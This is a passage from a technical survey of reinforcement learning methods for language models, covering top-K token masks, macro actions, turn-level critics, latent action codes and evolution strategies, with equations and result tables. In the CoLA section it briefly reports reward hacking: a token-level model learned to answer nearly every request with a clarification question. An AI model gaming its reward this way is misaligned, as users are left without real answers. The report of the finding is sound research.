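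A fixed prior from general text may also exclude actions that a particular environment needs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) address this in *Language Model Adaption for Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Action Space* with MIPO, which reduces the action space implicitly. MIPO starts with the pretrained model's prior over actions and adjusts it during training, using a penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. They prove that each update improves the penalized objective, but this doesn't guarantee that the reward rises at every step.

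### When only sampling is restricted

The published pseudocode for NLPO applies the mask when the model generates text, but not in the update's importance ratio. More generally, developers often generate training text with top-p sampling or top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. If the update then uses probabilities over the full vocabulary, the samples come from a different policy than the one being trained.

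Let m be the total probability of the tokens that remain after truncation. The sampler draws a token y with probability π̃(y) = π(y)/m, so

log π(y) = log π̃(y) + log m

An ordinary update follows the gradient of log π(y), although the samples come from π̃. This gradient is the sum of the gradients of log π̃(y) and log m. The gradient of log π̃(y) averages to zero over these samples, so a baseline's effects on that term cancel on average. Its effects on the log m term don't cancel, because the gradient of log m is the same for every token the sampler can choose.

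If outputs after a given prefix usually beat the baseline, the update raises m and makes the excluded tokens even less likely. If they usually fall short, the update lowers m and moves probability to the excluded tokens. In the household example, a failure after "walk to the garage" would raise the probability of nonsense such as "walk to the of". The sampler never picks these tokens while they remain excluded, so training gets no evidence from rewards that they are worse.

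Importance ratios can't fully correct for restricting the sampler's choices. For every token that the sampler can choose, the exact ratio between the full model and the sampler is m, the total probability that the full model gives to the allowed tokens. If m is 0.99 at each of 1,000 positions, the ratio for the whole output is about 0.00004. Even the exact ratio can't supply information about outputs that the sampler never generates. Higher numerical precision doesn't solve these problems either, though it reduces the mismatch between sampling and training software.

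Martin and colleagues trained a TrufLL network on masked samples, used importance ratios to correct the updates, and then removed the mask so that the network could choose from all words. With the 86-word vocabulary, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the version that kept its mask. With 14,810 words, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.35, and gave only 8% of its probability to words that the mask would have allowed.

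This is an extreme case because the network started with random parameters and never learned to avoid the excluded words. A pretrained model gives them very little probability, so the same mismatch should do less damage at first. But the mismatch can grow if training repeatedly moves probability to tokens the sampler excludes.

One remedy is to save the mask during sampling and apply it to the current model during the update. Both policies then choose from the same tokens, and the gradient of log m disappears.

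### Training on the four most likely tokens

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, make this restriction the centre of their method, RLPT. At each position, the model that generates the training text keeps only its K most likely tokens, usually four, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The update applies the saved mask to the current model and computes the importance ratio from the rescaled probabilities:

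ratio = π̃(y | prefix) / π̃_old(y | prefix)

Here π̃ is the current model and π̃_old is the model that generated the text, both with the same mask. The four tokens can change after each new round of sampling.

They trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. The tests covered mathematics, programming and two sets of questions about telecommunications equipment, called Datacom and Wireless. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

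| Method | Math-17k | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Datacom | Wireless | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 50.9 | 52.2 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with RLPT | 38.3 | 23.3 | 18.0 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 40.9 |
| DAPO | 36.4 | 20.7 | 17.3 | 54.4 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| DAPO with RLPT | 39.7 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 54.8 | 50.4 | 39.0 |

RLPT helped most clearly on Math-17k, where it added 3.6 points to GRPO and 3.3 points to DAPO. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 1.3 points over GRPO. The other results are mixed. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. RLPT's effects there range from a gain of about one problem to a loss of less than half a problem. On the programming test, the best trained model only matched the untrained one, and on Datacom all four trained models did worse. RLPT scored higher in nine of the twelve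 comparisons, but without results from several seeds, it's hard to tell how many of the small differences are real.

The evidence about stability comes from the gradient norm, which was lower and smoother with RLPT, while plain GRPO showed spikes. These spikes don't prove that training was about to fail. The mask also reduces some gradients automatically. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the four kept tokens have 0.99 in total, rescaling raises the token's probability to 0.909, so its logit changes by about 9% less when the model samples it. The test was also short, at 200 steps, and some of the collapses described earlier came after several hundred.

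Pang and colleagues compared plain GRPO with a version that masks both sampling and the update. A run with top-4 sampling and an ordinary update would show which of the two changes helped. If the gain came mainly from sampling, a developer could get it by changing one setting, although the mismatch between sampling and the update would remain.

The RLPT experiments also included a separate small network trained to select tokens. With this network, accuracy on Math-17k stopped at about 25%, the same as with no training, while RLPT reached about 40%. The small network was trained on a general set of questions and answers, so it lacked most of the language model's knowledge. Restricting the choices therefore helps only if the right tokens remain available.

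### How much noise does the mask remove?

Pang and colleagues attribute RLPT's benefit to reduced variance. If a token has probability p and the output has advantage A, sampling contributes a variance of p(1 − p)A² to the update of that token's logit. In their proof, they sum this variance over the excluded tokens and count the total as the reduction. They describe the result as removing noise from thousands of irrelevant tokens.

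However, the number of excluded tokens hardly matters. Since p(1 − p) is never larger than p, the reduction can't exceed A² times the total probability of the excluded tokens. This total is usually tiny. In correct mathematics answers by Qwen3-8B, 99.9% of the tokens were among the model's top four. If the remaining tokens hold 0.1% of the probability, the mask removes at most 0.001A² per position. For comparison, a single 60:40 choice between "walk" and "go" contributes 0.48A².

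The proof also leaves the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged, but rescaling raises them and can add variance. Suppose the top four tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, and the last 0.1 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Removing the other tokens eliminates about 0.1A² of variance, but rescaling raises the variance from the top four from 0.685A² to 0.735A². The net reduction is about 0.05A², half of what the proof implies.

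The experiments with different values of K suggest another explanation, which is that the gain came from removing tokens near the top of the ranking. This has much the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. Accuracy on Math-17k was highest with K = 4 and fell back towards that of plain GRPO with K = 32. With a vocabulary of 50,000, K = 32 already excludes more than 99.9% of tokens, so it should have kept nearly all of the benefit if the long tail of irrelevant tokens were the main problem. Comparing RLPT with GRPO at several temperatures would test this explanation.

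Removing rare tokens could still help in long outputs. If each token has a 0.1% chance of coming from outside the top four, a 1,000-token output has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Most of these tokens are probably harmless, but a nonsensical one can spoil an otherwise successful solution. By preventing this, the mask could improve the rollouts even if it barely changes the variance of each update.

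### Can the model still reach a correct answer?

A mask also removes useful tokens if they rank too low. Pang and colleagues measured this risk by checking how often the tokens of reference solutions were among the model's most likely choices. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K school mathematics. The last column shows the chance that the mask would keep every token of a 100-token solution if the tokens were independent.

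| Tokens kept | Share of reference tokens included | Chance that a whole solution is included |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.3% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 97.4% | 7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 24% |
| 32 | 99.2% | 45% |

Pang and colleagues' conclusion that the mask doesn't limit performance doesn't follow from the high shares in the middle column. The last column shows why, particularly for K = 4, the value they used in training. A 95.3% share means that almost five tokens in a typical 100-token solution would be unavailable.

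The last column is too pessimistic, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the reference solution. If the mask excludes "thus", the model may write "so" and reach the same answer. Pang and colleagues also report that most excluded tokens come at the very beginning of an answer or are rare symbols. To find out whether the mask blocks correct solutions, researchers would have to compare how many problems the model solves at least once in many attempts with the mask and without it.

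Pang and colleagues also examined correct answers that the models had generated themselves. In mathematics and programming, all the tokens in these answers were among the top eight. This is partly because a model that samples tokens by their probability will mostly choose likely ones. The measurement shows that the mask preserves solutions the model already finds, but not whether it blocks solutions the model would need to learn.

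As described earlier, comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning show that most of the tokens training promotes were already among the base model's top three. A top-4 mask would therefore permit most of the changes training makes, but it could delay or prevent some of the rest.

RLPT's mask can recover from some of these exclusions because it changes during training. If one of the four kept tokens repeatedly leads to failure, its logit falls, and the fifth-ranked token eventually takes its place. This works poorly when the right token ranks far down the list. If the household simulator accepts only "NAV:kitchen" and "NAV" ranks 50th as a first token, dozens of other tokens would have to fall below it before the mask included it. Training on the full vocabulary would also be difficult, but the model would have a small chance of sampling the command.

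A mask of fixed size also suits text poorly, because some positions have one sensible token and others have many. Pang and colleagues suggest using top-p sampling or a similar rule that adapts to the model's uncertainty instead. Martin and colleagues compared both kinds of mask on the 86-word vocabulary, using a general language model to choose which words to keep. Always keeping ten words gave a task score of 0.52, compared with 0.41 to 0.48 for masks of varying size. But it produced much less natural questions, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) of 151, compared with about 3 for the others. When only one or two words fit, a mask that always keeps ten must include several that don't.

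## Can several tokens be treated as one decision?

According to Yang and colleagues, the token is still the default unit of action for language models. An algorithm can also treat several consecutive tokens as one decision, which leaves fewer decisions to assign credit to but gives each one more possible values. For example, a 256-token output split into groups of 8 contains 32 decisions instead of 256. With a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, each decision has 32,016^8 possible values, or about 10^36. The number of possible outputs doesn't change, because (|V|^8)^32 = |V|^256, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

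The table compares group sizes for a 256-token output. The effective options are calculated using 0.3 nats of entropy per token, as before. The last column gives the sum of squared advantages divided by the reward's variance, for an algorithm that knows the exact chance of success at every boundary and gives each token its group's advantage.

| Tokens per group | Decisions | Possible values of each | Effective options for each | Noise with exact credit |
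|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 32,016 | 1.35 | 1 |
| 8 | 32 | about 10^36 | 11 | 8 |
| 64 | 4 | about 10^288 | about 220 million | 64 |
| 256 | 1 | about 10^1153 | about 2 × 10^33 | 256 |

The number of possible actions matters for an algorithm that has to compare them all. ETPO averages over 32,016 candidate next tokens, and the same average over groups of 8 tokens would have about 10^36 terms. PPO and GRPO only sample from the model, so they don't need the full list. The model still writes each group one token at a time, and it has learned from pretraining which tokens fit together. In effect it chooses among about 11 likely groups, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to teach it how to finish a phrase.

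Groups of 8 tokens also achieve most of the possible noise reduction and require estimating only an eighth as many values. If an algorithm samples nine continuations at each boundary, as VinePPO does, an output of 32 groups requires extra text equal to about 140 complete outputs, compared with about 1,150 if each token is treated separately.

Grouping tokens changes algorithms that use a critic or importance ratios, but not plain REINFORCE when all tokens share one reward. With GAE at λ = 0.95, the final reward contributes directly to the first token's advantage with a weight of about 0.000002 in a 256-token output, or 0.2 if λ applies once per group of 8 tokens. A group's importance ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. It corrects for more of the difference between models than per-token ratios do, without the extreme variance of a product over the whole output. If each token's ratio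 has a second moment of 1.01, the product's second moment is 1.08 for a group of 8 and 12.8 for all 256 tokens.

### Macro actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied grouping to PPO training on human preferences. The paper calls each group a macro action, a term from older research on planning. The model generates text as usual, and the algorithm then divides it into groups. The critic predicts future reward only at group boundaries, every token in a group gets the same advantage, and PPO clips the product of the group's token ratios.

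Suppose the groups are "walk to" and "the kitchen", and λ = 0. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 after "walk to" and the agent then finds food, both "the" and "kitchen" get an advantage of 0.6. The method is ordinary PPO when each token is its own group, and close to whole-output REINFORCE when the whole output is one group.

The main experiments used Gemma, a family of open models from Google. When training the 2-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, the new method needed about 1,700 updates to reach the reward that PPO reached after 3,700. Chai and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 1.7 to 2 times, with no extra computation per update. The table shows how often judges preferred the new method's replies to PPO's.

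| Task and model size | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2 billion parameters | 78% | 74% |
| Summaries, 7 billion parameters | 86% | 69% |
| Conversation, 2 billion parameters | 58% | 52% |
| Conversation, 7 billion parameters | 72% | 56% |

Each percentage comes from 50 comparisons, so any result between about 36% and 64% could be due to chance. The gain on summaries is clear, but the human judgements of conversation are inconclusive. Grouping also raised the success rate on programming problems in a single attempt, from 7.0% with PPO to 9.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.9% to 5.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

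Chai and colleagues attribute these gains to better credit assignment, because grouping puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward. But on summaries, treating the whole output as one group earned the highest reward, even though it gives no separate credit to any part. For these short texts, grouping may have helped mainly by making PPO depend less on an inaccurate critic. Ahmadian and colleagues' results with short replies suggest the same explanation.

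### Segments with estimated values

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes the critic. It divides an output into segments and, like VinePPO, uses extra rollouts to estimate how much each segment changed the chance of success. The segments can start and end anywhere, not only between reasoning steps as in VinePPO.

For short solutions, SPO finds the tokens that the model gave a probability below 0.9. In "walk to the kitchen", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, these are "walk", "the" and "kitchen". SPO ends a segment after every five such tokens and estimates the value at each boundary from nine rollouts. It then updates only the uncertain tokens, because the near-certain ones probably didn't cause the change in value.

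Guo and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K school mathematics. Their ablations separate the effect of segment credit from the effect of updating only uncertain tokens:

| Method | All tokens updated | Only uncertain tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit alone added 9.3 points, but it added only 3.1 when both methods updated just the uncertain tokens. Much of its benefit therefore overlaps with that of filtering for those tokens, which is simple and needs no extra rollouts. For a developer who uses GRPO, the filter is probably the better option to try first.

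For long solutions, SPO arranges its rollouts in a tree so that it can estimate values with fewer generated tokens. The model writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways. This produces 216 complete outputs with shared beginnings. If each output has 2,000 tokens, the tree requires about 198,000 generated tokens, compared with 432,000 for separate outputs. A segment's value is the average reward of all the outputs that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the six segments that start at the same point. Unlike VinePPO, SPO also trains on these rollouts.

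Guo and colleagues tested the tree on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They trained it with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 at different token limits during testing.

| Test limit | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

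When the token limit is generous, SPO's lead over GRPO shrinks to 0.8 points, or four problems. The model mainly learned to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but doesn't show that it can solve many more problems. Part of the lead may also come from SPO updating only uncertain tokens, since the GRPO run updated all of them.

A related method, TreePO, also assigns credit to segments of a tree. Yang and colleagues report that it branches where the model is uncertain and reuses stored computation to cut the compute needed for generation by up to 43%.

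### Where should a group end?

In MA-RLHF, Chai and colleagues compared four ways of grouping tokens: fixed lengths, random lengths (2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens), grammatical phrases, and groups that end when the next token would be less predictable. All four did better than PPO. Fixed and random lengths earned higher rewards than grammatical phrases, and GPT-4 rated random lengths best for relevance, coherence and consistency. This suggests that the benefit came from making fewer decisions, not from keeping phrases intact.

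No single group length was best. For summaries, the reward model gave its highest scores when the whole output was one group, while GPT-4 judged the summaries from groups of 5 tokens best. For conversation, the reward model's scores were highest with groups of 10. A developer would have to tune the length for each task, and the best length could depend on how the results are judged.

The choice of boundaries mattered more in SPO's tests on short solutions. Cutting after every five uncertain tokens gave higher accuracy than cutting at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens, even though it used fewer extra rollouts. A boundary in the middle of near-certain text wastes rollouts, because the chance of success is almost the same on both sides. Cutting after every two uncertain tokens was only slightly better than cutting after every five, but cutting after every 100 was much worse.

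For long solutions, SPO starts a new segment every 600 tokens, which could split a calculation. The estimates are still valid because the model can continue from any prefix, but credit is less precise because a segment that contains both a good idea and a mistake gets a single advantage.

### A critic over turns

An agent's output divides naturally into turns, because the environment responds after each one. *ArCHer* trains its critic turn by turn but still trains the model token by token. It was designed to address two problems with older methods that learn from stored data. The reward has to pass back through every token of a long conversation if each token is an action, but treating each turn as an action means the algorithm must search an "enormous, variable-size action space" for the best one.

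The upper level of ArCHer learns the value of complete turns:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × V(s′)

V(s) ← average of Q(s, a) over outputs sampled from the current model

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the model's next output, r is the reward for that turn, s′ is the conversation after the environment responds, and γ is the discount between turns. ArCHer can estimate the average from a few sampled outputs, so it never has to search all possible turns.

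The lower level trains the model with REINFORCE inside each turn. Every token gets the turn's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), instead of a reward from the environment. Suppose the household agent's chance of finding food is 0.4 before it acts and 0.7 after "walk to the kitchen". Each of the four tokens gets an advantage of 0.3, even though the agent hasn't found food yet.

*ArCHer* proves that turn-level and token-level critics need equally broad stored data, because a stored conversation contains the same text however an algorithm divides it. This holds even though there are far more possible turns than tokens. The worst-case bound on the error in advantages is γ√L times as large for the token-level critic as for the turn-level one, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, it is 7.6 times as large.

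In the game Twenty Questions, a model tried to identify one of 157 hidden words and lost a point for each question. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Most of these experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. ArCHer also worked with Mistral 7B on a ten-word version of the game, and the larger model learned faster.

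The hundredfold saving can't be attributed to grouping alone, because ArCHer also reuses old conversations, while PPO discards them. When the researchers restricted ArCHer to its 48 most recent rollouts in a similar game about cities, training became unstable. Comparing turn-level and token-level critics trained on the same stored data would give a better measure of grouping's contribution. The researchers tried a token-level method that learns from stored data but couldn't get it to score above zero.

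A turn can also be too coarse to treat as one decision. In the game about cities, where questions were longer and more varied, adding a separate baseline for each token improved ArCHer considerably. Modern agents may reason for thousands of tokens before acting, so a critic that evaluates only whole turns leaves most of the credit assignment problem unsolved within each turn.

### Updating the last turn first

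In 2026, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba proposed a method that assigns credit to turns without a critic. They use the term "sequence-level reinforcement learning" for treating the complete output of one turn as an action, whereas token-level reinforcement learning treats each token as an action.

Some researchers argue that no existing algorithm both trains without a critic and guarantees convergence over several turns. PPO is guaranteed to converge only if its critic is perfect. GRPO compares every turn with the average reward from the start of the task, even if earlier turns have changed the chance of success. This error cancels on average without clipping, but clipping can prevent that.

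Their method, SeeUPO, samples several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does. It then updates the turns one at a time, starting with the last. After each update, it multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio of the turn it has just updated:

Mₜ = (new probability of turn t / old probability of turn t) × Mₜ₊₁

For the last turn, M is the attempt's reward minus the group average. Suppose the agent goes to the kitchen in half of its attempts and to the garage in the other half. In the kitchen, it is equally likely to open the fridge, which has food, or the oven, which is empty. The garage has no food. If the reward is 1 for finding food and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.25. Kitchen attempts then have an advantage of 0.75 when the agent opens the fridge and −0.25 when it opens the oven, for an average of 0.25.

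If the first update raises the probability of "open the fridge" from 0.5 to 0.6, the two advantages become 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 and −0.25 × 0.8 = −0.2, and their average rises to 0.35. When SeeUPO then updates the first turn, it credits "walk to the kitchen" based on the agent's updated behavior in the kitchen.

Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the advantages are accurate, that each update finds the best policy within its allowed range, and that the policy for one turn can change without affecting the others. In practice, they estimate advantages from eight rollouts, take gradient steps, and use the same parameters for every turn. They acknowledge that sharing parameters violates the last assumption, but argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns. Even so, updating the policy for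 the first turn can undo part of an earlier update for the last turn.

The theorem also gives no limit on how long convergence takes, and SeeUPO doesn't make it easier for a model to find its first success.

The experiments used two benchmarks in which an agent calls software tools for up to ten steps. In AppWorld the agent works with simulated apps, and BFCL v4 tests whether the agent calls the right functions. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each task.

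| Method | AppWorld, Qwen3-14B | BFCL, Qwen3-14B | AppWorld, Qwen2.5-14B | BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.2% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 25.5% |
| PPO | 35.1% | 43.8% | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| GRPO | 40.4% | 44.5% | 35.5% | 46.3% |
| GSPO | 32.9% | 45.8% | 24.1% | 50.8% |
| SeeUPO | 63.6% | 58.0% | 50.9% | 55.3% |

SeeUPO came first in all four settings, by 4.5 to 23 points. Training with GRPO and GSPO collapsed on AppWorld with Qwen2.5, while SeeUPO remained stable in every setting. SeeUPO's training steps took about 1.5 times as long as those of the other methods, but it needed half as many processors as PPO.

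The comparison may be unfair to GSPO because all the methods used a clipping limit of 0.2. That is normal for GRPO but about 500 times as wide as the limits used in the GSPO paper for its length-normalised ratio. At 0.2, GSPO probably clipped almost nothing, which could explain some of its instability.

Ablations with Qwen3-14B support updating turns in reverse order, but they don't support the guarantee as the explanation for SeeUPO's results. Averaged over both benchmarks, SeeUPO scored 60.8% in reverse order, 55.2% in chronological order, and 42.3% in random order. The best competing method averaged 42.4%, so updating turns separately in either chronological or reverse order seems to matter more than starting from the last turn.

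Rescaling the advantages mattered even more. SeeUPO's score on AppWorld fell from 63.6% to 39.9% without any rescaling, although that version fits the theory. Dividing by each group's standard deviation breaks the theory's guarantee but gave an average of 60.3%, almost the same as the full method. These are good results for agents that use tools, but they don't depend on meeting the theorem's conditions.

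### Teaching a model reusable actions before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can also teach a model which groups of tokens are useful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*. They taught the model during mid-training, when a pretrained model continues to learn from expert examples. An action abstraction is a high-level intention that covers several smaller actions. For example, "search the graph breadth-first" could cover the next ten lines of a program.

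Their theory makes two claims. For a given level of error, the number of expert examples needed to rule out useless actions grows roughly as m × log n, where n is the number of possible actions and m is the size of the smallest set that works well on every task. Reinforcement learning then needs at most a number of iterations proportional to

S × (k − 1) / (1 − γ^τ)

where S is the number of states, k is the number of actions that remain, γ is the discount per step and τ is how many steps each action lasts. With γ = 0.99, actions that last eight steps reduce the bound by a factor of about 7.7, provided that k stays the same.

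The argument works only if a small set of reusable skills covers most tasks. Arbitrary groups of tokens don't meet that condition. If any eight tokens can form an action, the number of actions rises from 32,016 to about 10^36, which far outweighs the benefit of longer actions. The argument also requires a discount factor γ below 1, because the bound is infinite when γ is 1, the value used in most language model training. The proof covers policy iteration, a textbook algorithm that evaluates every state, but the experiments used GRPO.

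The method, RA3, learns abstractions from Python code. After each line, the model either goes straight to the next line or first writes a short comment. It gets more reward when the expert's next lines become easier to predict, and a small penalty for each comment. The model therefore learns to write comments only where they help explain the code that follows. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the code with these comments added. They used about a billion tokens of code and compared RA3 with ordinary next-token training on the same data. The table gives average accuracy on four programming benchmarks before reinforcement learning.

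| Model | Before mid-training | Next-token training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

RA3 added 4.5 and 4.9 points over next-token training for the small models but only 1.2 for the largest, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. During GRPO training on 7,700 programming problems, models prepared with RA3 learned faster and reached higher final accuracy on four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran two or three seeds for each model.

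The size of the penalty determined whether the comments were useful. With a very small penalty, the model commented on almost every line, which gave no advantage over next-token training. With a large one, it stopped writing comments. At the best setting, it commented on fewer than 40% of lines.

The experiments don't show that reinforcement learning became easier because there were fewer actions. GRPO still gave one advantage to the whole program, and the model could still write any token at any position. RA3 also gave the models a better starting point, which could by itself explain the faster learning. To separate these effects, researchers could compare RA3 with a next-token model that has the same accuracy before reinforcement learning, or give each comment and the code below it a separate advantage.

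## Can the search be moved out of the text?

Masks and macro actions change how training treats tokens, but the model still explores by sampling different tokens. Training can also explore by varying something other than the tokens and letting the model produce text from it. One method varies a small set of learned codes, another varies the activations inside the network, and evolution strategies vary the model's weights.

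### A code for each token

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action*, introduced CoLA, which adds a choice before each token. A policy network picks one of 64 codes, called latent actions, and the language model writes a token that fits the code. Nobody defines the codes in advance. CoLA learns and uses them in five steps:

1. An inverse dynamics model, meaning a network that infers an action from its result, reads a passage and its next token and assigns a code.
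2. A small module added to Llama-3.1-8B learns to use that code to predict the token. It trains together with the inverse dynamics model, so the codes come to mark distinctions that help prediction.
3. The policy network, which has 2 billion parameters and sees only the passage, learns to predict the code.
4. The language model learns a type of task from examples, with the codes in place.
5. Reinforcement learning changes only the policy network.

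The codes tend to group related words. One covers programming languages such as Java and Python, and another covers "give" and "offering". After "walk to the", one code might lead to "kitchen" and another to "garage".

The language model always writes its most likely token for the chosen code, so at most 64 different tokens can follow any prefix. CoLA therefore resembles a learned mask. It doesn't reduce the number of decisions, because each code covers only one token.

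The reduction from 128,000 tokens to 64 codes also overstates how much easier each decision becomes. On held-out text, Llama-3.1-8B had an average prediction loss of 1.77 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about 5.9 equally likely tokens. With the inferred code, the loss fell to 0.45 nats. The policy must supply roughly the difference, 1.32 nats, equivalent to choosing among 3.7 equally likely codes.

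Jia and colleagues compared CoLA with ordinary token-level training of the same base model. The table gives scores on ALFWorld (the household simulator described earlier) and ScienceWorld (which simulates simple science experiments in text) before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Token-level training | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 → 38.2 | 41.0 → 42.4 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 68.6 → 68.6 | 75.7 → 77.9 |
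| ALFWorld, new tasks | 67.9 → 71.6 | 70.9 → 74.6 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 17.0 → 18.0 | 24.7 → 28.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 17.5 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 21.8 |

CoLA finished ahead on every benchmark, but about three-quarters of its average lead existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added an average of 2.5 points to CoLA and 1.0 to the token-level model, although the token-level model gained more on mathematics. These results give some support to the claim that a smaller action space makes reinforcement learning more effective, but the differences are small enough that another seed could change them.

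The evidence on reward hacking is more striking. When Jia and colleagues removed the drift penalty, the token-level model learned to respond to almost any request by asking for clarification. When prompted for the longest river in Africa, it asked what "the longest river in Africa" meant, while CoLA named the Nile. CoLA probably avoided this because reinforcement learning did not change its language model. A developer could freeze most of a model without using codes, so this advantage may not depend on having only 64 actions.

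Learning the codes took 200 billion tokens of text, half of which was also used to train the policy. After that, reinforcement learning updated less than a quarter as many parameters as the token-level method. That much initial training would be hard to justify for one task, but a developer could reuse the codes for many. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) extends CoLA to conversations about images. Because paired images and text are scarce, its method also learns codes from text alone.

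### Steering the network's activations

A code could save more if it lasted for many steps. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues developed such codes at Google and called the method internal reinforcement learning (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). They tested it on small networks trained from scratch to predict an agent's movements, not on language models.

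In one environment, the agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid and must visit coloured squares in a set order. In the other, it has a similar goal but controls the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. The networks had learned from recordings of shorter tasks, and the test tasks combined familiar parts in new ways.

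Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Internal reinforcement learning changes these numbers halfway through the network:

e ← e + U × e

Here e is the list of activations and U is a matrix that steers them. A second network, the metacontroller, produces U from a code of eight numbers. At every step, a switch keeps or replaces the current code, so a code kept for 15 steps steers 15 movements. In a household agent, one code might mean "go to the kitchen" and last until the agent arrives.

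The metacontroller learns codes that make each movement easier to predict from complete recordings, including what happens later. A penalty limits how much information the codes carry. The original network stays frozen. In both environments, the metacontroller learned to switch codes when the agent's goal changed, although the recordings did not label the goals.

During reinforcement learning, a new policy uses only past information to choose a code each time the switch triggers a new choice. The frozen network chooses the individual movements.

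When the pretrained network explored by sampling movements, it completed a test task in about one in a million attempts. A version of GRPO that trained the network this way therefore had almost no successes to learn from and failed. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the other methods learned within a million episodes.

The saving in the grid task comes from choosing among subgoals instead of individual movements. The test task has 12 squares, grouped into six subgoals, and each subgoal is one of four familiar pairs. If every code reliably led to one of those pairs, random choices would succeed on average once in 4^6 = 4,096 attempts. By contrast, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, possible sequences of 100 movements.

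Making fewer decisions also made it easier to learn from success. Kobayashi and colleagues tested a version that chose a new code at every step, which also started with a relatively high success rate but failed to improve. They show mathematically that the noise in the policy's update grows with the number of movements when the update adds up a term for each movement, but not when one code controls the whole sequence.

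These tasks suit the method unusually well because they consist of reusable parts, all of which appear in the recordings. A mathematical proof may not divide into such parts as neatly. Individual codes were also unreliable. When the researchers inserted a "go to blue" code partway through the robot's route, the success rate for reaching blue rose only from 23% to 36%. The metacontroller needed cleaner demonstrations than the original network did. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was controlled, and they suggest testing the method next on reasoning in language models.

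### Changing the weights

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, explore by making random changes to a model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update has four steps:

1. Make 30 altered versions of the model by adding a small random number to every weight.
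2. Have each version answer the training problems, always writing its most likely token.
3. Average each version's rewards, then subtract the mean of the 30 averages and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Move the original weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

The update is

θ ← θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

where θ is the model's weights, α is the step size, N is the number of versions, ε is a version's random change before scaling, and Z is its normalised score. GRPO normalises rewards in the same way but uses the scores to change the probabilities of tokens, which requires calculating a gradient. Evolution strategies apply them directly to the weight changes. This saves memory, and the software can store a random seed for each version instead of a full copy.

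REINFORCE adds up a noisy term for every token, whereas in evolution strategies each altered version of the model contributes one score multiplied by one set of random numbers, whether it writes 10 tokens or 10,000.

Length can still matter indirectly, because a small change in the weights can alter an early token and everything after it. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, use this to explain why testing each weight change in both directions, a standard way to reduce noise, didn't help on school mathematics. The two versions' answers can diverge so early that comparing them cancels little noise.

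### The cost of searching billions of weights

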